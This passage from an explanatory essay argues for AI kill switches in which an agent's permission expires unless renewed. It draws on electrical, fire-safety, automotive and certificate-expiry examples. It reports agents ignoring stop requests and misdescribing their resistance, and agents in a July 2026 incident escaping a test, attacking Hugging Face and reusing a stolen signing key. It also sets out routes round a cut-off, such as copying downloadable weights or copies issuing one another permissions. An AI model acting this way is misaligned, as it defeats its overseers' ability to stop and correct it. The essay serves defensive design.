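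Where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. But a controller that reads an agent's records and renews automatically is also an automated scorer. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' words matched their actions in only 43 per cent of the runs in which they resisted, and recommend tamper-proof logs of agents' tool use. A controller, like the key-holders, therefore needs a source of information that the agent can't alter. Requiring several key-holders to agree also means that the agent would have to mislead more people.

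A lapsed permission is weaker evidence than a stop command that a person objects to what the agent is doing, because a permission can also lapse when a cable breaks. In the earlier example, controller outages tripped every agent 105 times a year. If people also stopped the agent deliberately once a year, only one lapse in 106 would reflect anyone's judgement. With the off-switch game's numbers, a lapse would raise the agent's estimate of the probability that its action was bad from 40 per cent to only 40.4 per cent. Thorstad's argument would then have almost no force, and the agent would still value continuing to run at 1.9 points.

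The controller can restore most of the lost information by sending a signed stop notice whenever people decide to stop the agent. If the notice never arrived, the agent would still stop when its permission expired. The signature matters because Biyani and colleagues found that each of the seven models they tested ignored more stop requests on at least one of two sets of tasks when it could not check who had sent them.

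Soares and colleagues would object to relying on the cut-off. They consider it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", and compare it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. A capable enough agent might get around limits that look solid to their designers. This is a good reason to keep working on agents' preferences, but not a reason to leave out the cut-off. Nobody can yet confirm that an agent's preferences are right, and electricians fit RCDs even though manufacturers try to make appliances that don't leak current.

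### A second supply

An RCD controls only the power that passes through it. A cordless hedge trimmer keeps cutting when the house loses power, because its battery is a second supply. An agent could find one in several ways:

| Second supply | Who could still stop the agent |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's program on another computer, using the same model | The company that provides the model |
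| Stolen model weights | Whoever controls the computers they run on |
| Weights that anyone may download | Whoever controls the computers they run on |

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Once the weights have spread, the developer can't switch the copies off. An agent doesn't need to steal weights that are free to download, such as those of Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the models that Biyani and colleagues tested. Its roughly 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can carry in about seven minutes. That is longer than the 66 seconds that the earlier example allowed after the last renewal, but an agent could start the copy while its permission was still valid.

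Developers' duties to keep a working switch, such as those in H.R. 9917, don't cover copies of the agent on other people's computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the larger process, because other systems may already be acting on the component's output.

### The July 2026 incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat in a test, not to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity tasks, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues, events went roughly as follows:

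- **May:** During training, agents began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied software packages.
- **8 July:** Agents in the cybersecurity test got onto the internet through that server and set up a new message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it.
- **11–13 July:** About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and agents ran code on 41 of its servers.
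- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.
- **23 July:** Staff reported that they had shut down every job running that family of models.
- **29 July:** They found another version of the model still running and shut it down.

The agents also launched attacks from a customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal, and programs they had planted at Hugging Face checked for new commands every five seconds. This gave them access to other companies' machines, but the models themselves were running in OpenAI's own tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, from a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is evading human control.

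Expiring permissions could therefore have stopped these agents, but only if someone had withheld a renewal. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, so they would presumably have renewed its permission. Making renewal depend on a working monitor might have changed the outcome. OpenAI found that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

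The model version that staff found on 29 July is a stronger argument for the default. It was still running six days after the reported shutdown because people had to find it before they could stop it. If it had needed a renewable permission to run, and OpenAI had stopped renewing permissions for the whole family, it would have stopped within minutes, even if no one knew it existed.

On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier attack, including a signing key, and used it to make themselves administrators of the package server again. Other agents had set up automatic messages that went out to the message board after their runs had ended. So someone has to look for stolen keys and planted programs even after a permission expires.

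### What solar panels do in a power cut

Electricity companies also have to deal with second supplies. When a utility cuts the power to a street for repairs, rooftop solar panels could keep the wires live and electrocute a worker. IEEE 1547, the US standard for connecting local generators to the grid, therefore requires every generator to disconnect itself. Under the 2018 edition, a solar inverter, which converts the panels' output for household use, uses the grid's voltage as its holding signal and must stop feeding a cut-off section of the grid within two seconds.

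That signal can be false if the houses on the street happen to use as much power as their panels produce, because the voltage and frequency may then stay normal after the grid has gone. Many inverters therefore keep nudging the frequency. A working grid is too large for the nudges to shift its frequency, but on an isolated street the frequency drifts until the inverters trip. Copies of an agent could similarly keep one another running by issuing their own permissions, so a cut-off has to test whether the real controller is still there, for example with a fresh challenge that only the controller can answer.

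The equivalent rule for AI would require every supplier of computing power to stop any agent whose permission had lapsed. The electrical rule works because utilities decide which generators may connect, and manufacturers have their inverters tested against the standard. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer needs no such approval. Chip licences would come closest to it, but they would not cover chips people already own. Inverters also reconnect automatically by default once the grid has been normal for five minutes, and a stopped agent should be harder to restart than that.

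Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a global shutdown almost impossible, told Hall that local cut-offs could be enough for the incidents so far. For the worst cases, he has explored the much more speculative idea of using AI agents to hunt down and disrupt a rogue system. Nobody knows exactly when local measures would stop being enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how far AI would have to spread before an off switch became infeasible.

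Vermeer also doubts that companies would use even a switch that was easy to build, because shutting down a system costs them money and helps their competitors. They would face the same consequences whenever they declined to renew an expiring permission, and the easiest way to avoid them would be to let a program renew every permission without checking anything.

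## When is a default to off the more dangerous choice?

Safety may give companies a better reason than profit to keep an agent running. If an agent is steering a vehicle or balancing a power grid, stopping it can cause the kind of accident that a kill switch is supposed to prevent.

### The safe-state test

A default to off works if the machine's off state stays safe without further action. A hedge trimmer meets this condition because stopped blades don't cut anybody. A ventilator that breathes for a patient can't safely switch off, so hospital ventilators have backup batteries and alarms, and staff keep a hand-squeezed bag nearby. An airliner has no safe off state until it lands, so aircraft with electronic controls carry several flight computers, and the pilots can still steer if one fails.

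Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. They distinguish four ways a system can respond to a fault:

| Response | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Keeps working at full performance | An airliner that loses one of several flight computers |
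| Fail-degraded | Keeps working safely, but less well | A car engine that limits its speed so the driver can get home |
| Fail-safe | Stops working and moves to a defined safe condition | A hedge trimmer on an active RCD |
| Fail-unsafe | Cannot stay safe | Westinghouse's first air brake after a hose bursts |

Switching off a part can be safe for that part but dangerous for the whole machine. Stolte and colleagues describe a car whose wheels are steered by two electric motors under electronic control. If one motor develops a fault, its safe condition is to go limp. The car can still steer if the other motor is strong enough, but if the car had only one motor, nobody could steer it. An AI agent is usually also part of something larger, so a designer has to check whether switching it off is safe for everything that depends on it.

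A safe state may also take time to reach. A self-driving car on a motorway is safe once it has parked off the road, but something has to drive it there. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) uses the term "fault-tolerant time interval" for the time available to reach a safe state before the failure becomes critical.

Some agents can cause accidents but also prevent them. Fowler, in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, criticises the argument that self-driving cars will make roads safer because human error contributes to 85 per cent of accidents. This argument leaves out the many accidents that human drivers avoid. Anyone choosing a default for an agent also has to count the harm the agent prevents while it is running.

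### Fire suppression

Many fire suppression systems are energise-to-trip because a false trip does harm. On an offshore oil platform, the system may spray the equipment with seawater. In Control Global's *Failing safely with shutdown systems* (2005), the engineer Bridget Fitzpatrick explains that a false shutdown of a process generally wastes only the product being made, while a false release of water can ruin equipment.

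The drawback is that a broken wire can go unnoticed. Edward Marszal, another engineer in the discussion, says the US fire alarm code requires automatic monitoring of the circuits so that staff can repair faults quickly. He considers the remaining difference in safety between the two designs quite small. For systems that release gas, FIA's *Fixed gaseous fire extinguishing systems*, a British trade guide, reports that standards recommend waiting until two detectors have detected a fire and then delaying the release by up to 30 seconds.

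For the pumps that supply the water, by contrast, the dangerous failure is not starting. A third engineer, Ian Gibson, quotes an international standard under which the pumps should start automatically if they lose their connection to the control room. This reverses the RCD's design, because the signal keeps the pumps off and they start when it is lost. Fitzpatrick replies that many platforms don't set up their pumps this way because they have staff on board, spare pumps and weekly tests.

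A power cut can also trigger a system that is supposed to need power to act. On 28 July 1998, thirteen workers at a US laboratory in Idaho were opening circuit breakers before maintenance. As the last breaker opened, the fire system released carbon dioxide into the building without sounding its warning. One worker died and three others needed hospital treatment.

Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Identification of the Specific Mechanism* (1999) traced the accident to a control panel. As the panel switched from mains power to its battery, its processor briefly had too little voltage and produced random signals, some of which matched the command to release the gas. Investigators cut the power to such panels more than 1,000 times, and the release mechanism fired in more than 30 of these tests, or about 3 per cent. Someone who cut the power only 20 times would have had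 about a 54 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. A company should therefore let an agent's permission lapse many times in testing, at different points in its work.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine stops under control, then cuts it.
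- Category 2 also stops the machine under control but leaves the power on, for example so that a robot arm can hold up a weight.

Cutting the power isn't always the fastest way to stop a machine. A heavy drum may spin for minutes after the power is cut, while its motor could brake it in seconds. An emergency stop must end with the power off, so it has to be category 0 (power is cut immediately) or category 1 (power is cut after a controlled stop).

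The right category for an agent depends on what it is doing when its permission lapses:

| Task | Suitable stop | What the company has to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Category 0 | A unique reference for each payment |
| Database migration | Category 1 | Small batches, a record of progress and the old data |
| Grid balancing | Category 2 for the battery, with the agent off | A simpler program that can take over at once |

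Suppose an agent is moving £10,000 between two accounts at the same bank. The bank's database treats the withdrawal and the deposit as one transaction, so if the agent stops between them, the database cancels both. A payment to another bank is harder, because the bank may accept the order just before the kill switch stops the agent, leaving the agent with no record of it. Whoever resumes the work may then pay again. If each order has a unique reference, the bank can recognise and reject the duplicate. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, reviews systems that work this way and concludes that a log on the agent's side is not enough.

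Suppose an agent is migrating a database of 10 million customer records to a new format at 5,000 records a second, which takes about 33 minutes. If it uses a single transaction, a category 0 stop after 30 minutes loses all the work. If it doesn't use transactions, the stop may leave some records half converted. If it works in batches of 10,000 records, a category 1 stop can let it finish the current batch within two seconds and record its position before cutting it off. The company's website keeps using the old data until the last batch is done.

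A controlled stop also gives a misbehaving agent more time to act. An ordinary program should therefore take over from the agent and finish the batch, and a timer should cut the power after, say, ten seconds even if the batch isn't finished.

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second, or the frequency drifts from its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe. Suppose an agent controls a battery that is supplying 80 megawatts when the agent's permission lapses. If the battery disconnects, other plants have to replace 80 megawatts at once. If it stays at 80 megawatts, it may soon be supplying too much or too little.

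The battery should therefore stay on while a simpler program takes over. The program could supply 20 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz that the frequency falls below 50, so at 49.8 hertz the battery would supply 40 megawatts. The agent might do better by forecasting demand, but the simple program needs only a frequency meter. It can stay in reserve while the agent's permission is valid and start without a command when the permission lapses, just as the fire pumps start when the control-room connection is lost.

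The grid fails the safe-state test because it needs constant balancing. The agent can still default to off, as long as a person or another program can take over the balancing. If neither could, the company would have a good reason not to give the agent the job.

### Undoing half-finished work

Some tasks are unsafe to abandon halfway and hard to finish without the agent. Suppose an agent's permission lapses after it has reserved stock, charged a customer and booked a courier, but before it has sent the order to the warehouse. Database engineers handle such cases with a "saga", which pairs each step with another that reverses its effect. Here, the company would cancel the courier, refund the customer and then release the stock.

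*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require a matching undo step for every action that affects an outside system. According to the paper, this is the part of its design that current systems are furthest from meeting. Undoing actions is harder when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's work may disrupt another's.

Research on the problem is thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back an agent's changes. It found none that scored how well a system can undo the effects of an agent's tools after the agent's authority has lapsed, as happens when a permission expires. The survey also notes that payments and messages often can't literally be undone. A refund is a second payment, and the recipient of an email may already have read it.

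If a lapsed permission blocks every action, it also blocks undo steps such as the refund. *Agent libOS* treats each undo step as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. A company could give an ordinary program permission only to reverse recorded steps.

*SagaLLM* (2025) stores each step's inputs, outputs and context so that the system can reverse the step even if the original agent is unavailable. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model for some of this work, such as finding the inputs for an undo step, and that the model can make mistakes.

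### Two expired certificates

Digital certificates show what can happen when millions of people depend on a permission that expires. A certificate is a signed file used to verify a piece of software or a computer until a fixed date.

At 4.30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile network O2. The software failed, and all of O2's 25 million direct customers lost service to some degree, as did customers of other companies that used its network. The outage lasted almost 23 hours, according to the regulator Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019). Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix and then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that the fault also affected SoftBank customers in Japan, London's transport timetables and some NHS trusts.

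Ericsson had written the certificate into the software, and nobody had told O2 that this was a risk. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps to protect its network.

Five months later, a certificate behind the signatures of nearly all Firefox browser add-ons, which are extra features such as ad blockers, expired. Mooney estimates in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* that 40 to 50 per cent of Firefox users had add-ons. They stopped working for millions of users, according to Saint-Andre and Miller's *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019).

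Mozilla, which makes Firefox, knew when the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement. But the team that signed add-ons believed that Firefox didn't check the expiry date, and the team that maintained the checks may not have realised that it did. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that the company's test plan didn't cover expiring certificates.

Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) reports that Mozilla began sending out a fix in less than nine hours, and that it took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. Part of the delay came from good security, since Mozilla kept its master signing key offline and an engineer had to drive to it. The fix was also an add-on that needed a signature, but staff had switched off the signing system to limit the damage. Some users lost data, and Mozilla released its last fix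 almost three weeks after the outage.

Neither certificate was meant as an emergency shutdown, so these failures show the harm expiry can cause but not the harm it can prevent. An agent's permission is also shorter-lived. The cut-off renews it thousands of times a day, so a fault in renewal soon shows up. The greater risk is a certificate inside the controller that lasts for years and nobody has practised replacing. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks on test computers forward to find such problems early.

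Firefox checked add-ons about once a day, at different times for different users, so the add-ons didn't all stop at once. If the checks were evenly spread, about a quarter of users would have been affected after six hours. Controllers could stagger their certificates' expiry dates so that agents don't all stop at once either. A company shouldn't rely on its agents to repair a controller, because the repair tools have to work while those agents are off.

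### Blocking renewals as an attack

An attacker can stop an agent by blocking its renewals, without stealing a key or forging a signature. With the 60-second permission described earlier, blocking renewals for 48 seconds can be enough. A criminal could demand a ransom to end the interference, or stop a grid-balancing agent on the coldest evening of the year.

However, an attacker who can block messages can also block a stop command and keep a dangerous agent running. The safe-state test helps to decide whether this is worse than a forced stop. Stopping a payment agent may only delay some payments, whereas letting it run could empty the account. A grid operator can tolerate a forced stop only if the fallback works. Sending renewals by two separate routes makes it harder to force a stop, because the attacker has to block both.

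An attacker may also want the fallback to take over. Suppose staff pay invoices by hand when the agent is off, and check them less carefully than the agent does. A criminal could block the renewals that keep the agent on and then send a false invoice. The fallback therefore needs checks at least as strict as the agent's.

### When staff bypass the protection

People may disable a protective device that often interrupts their work. A 2006 study by Germany's industrial accident insurers estimated that workers permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The figure includes bypasses made for any reason, such as to work faster, so it doesn't show how many were due to spurious trips. Emerson's *DeltaV SIS Fire and Gas Capabilities* (2021), a manufacturer's paper on fire systems, warns that staff may ignore alarms after too many false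 ones.

If staff bypass a cut-off for even four days a year, it is unavailable about 1 per cent of the time, which alone rules out SIL 2.

People also bypass protections for good reasons. Gibson writes that some platform operators isolate their fire pumps to protect divers, and recalls a platform that was lost when a fire broke out while its pumps were isolated. During its outage, Mozilla sent out an update that stopped Firefox from rechecking add-ons, so they kept working for users whose browsers hadn't yet run the check. Mozilla removed this bypass once it had a proper fix.

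Banning bypasses would probably lead people to use them in secret. It would be safer to have each bypass expire after, say, an hour unless a named person renewed it, much like the timer suggested earlier for the safety controllers' key.

### What businesses stand to lose

In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and says organisations need to plan for one. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava expects some opposition to the bill because shutdown functions are costly to build and existing systems may lack them. But Bhargava also says some companies already ask AI suppliers for similar powers in their contracts, because they can't unplug software that runs on someone else's computers. A business may therefore want its own way to shut down an AI system even if it opposes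 a switch that others control.

A company can estimate which default costs less. Suppose that once in 20 years an agent would do £2 million of damage that only a default to off could prevent, an average of £100,000 a year. Suppose also that controller outages stop the agent 105 times a year, as in the earlier example:

| Agent | Cost of each needless stop | Cost per year | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|
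| Payments | £200 | £21,000 | Off |
| Grid balancing, no fallback | £5,000 | £525,000 | On |
| Grid balancing, with fallback | £200 | £21,000 | Off |

The fallback makes off the cheaper default for the grid agent, provided it costs less than £79,000 a year to maintain. If a more reliable controller cut outages to 20 a year or fewer, defaulting to off would cost no more than defaulting to on, even without a fallback. These figures leave out harm to people outside the company, which a business has less reason to count.

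### Restricting an agent in stages

Several critics argue that a kill switch is too blunt. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that it should be "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade an AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader shutdown may do more collateral damage, but accept that some incidents may justify one. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) favours containment instead.

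*MI9* (2025), a system for supervising agents, sets out four stages. It warns that abruptly stopping a trading agent could leave its investments unhedged, meaning without the offsetting trades that limit losses. Its stages are:

1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and people review high-risk decisions.
2. It may finish its current task but can't plan new ones until someone has reviewed it.
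3. It loses some of its tools or can use them only to read.
4. It moves to an isolated environment where its tools return simulated results.

MI9 terminates the agent only if these measures fail. In a test on 1,033 simulated scenarios, it detected 99.8 per cent of violations but blocked only about 58 per cent of attempts as they happened. A language model generated and judged the scenarios, so the results may not apply to real agents.

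Stages like these are energise-to-trip, because something has to detect the problem and order each restriction. If the detector fails, the agent keeps all its powers. A designer can combine stages with a default to off by giving each power its own expiry time:

- After 60 seconds without a renewal, the agent can no longer spend money, delete files or send messages.
- After 10 minutes, it can no longer read company data.
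- After an hour, its program stops, and the company keeps its saved work.

A five-minute controller outage would then interrupt the agent's work without making it lose its place. When people decide to stop the agent, they can skip the stages and withdraw all its powers at once. The order in which powers expire should depend on the job. A trading agent could lose its power to make new investments after 60 seconds but keep its power to reduce existing risks for another ten minutes, while a person or a simpler program takes over.
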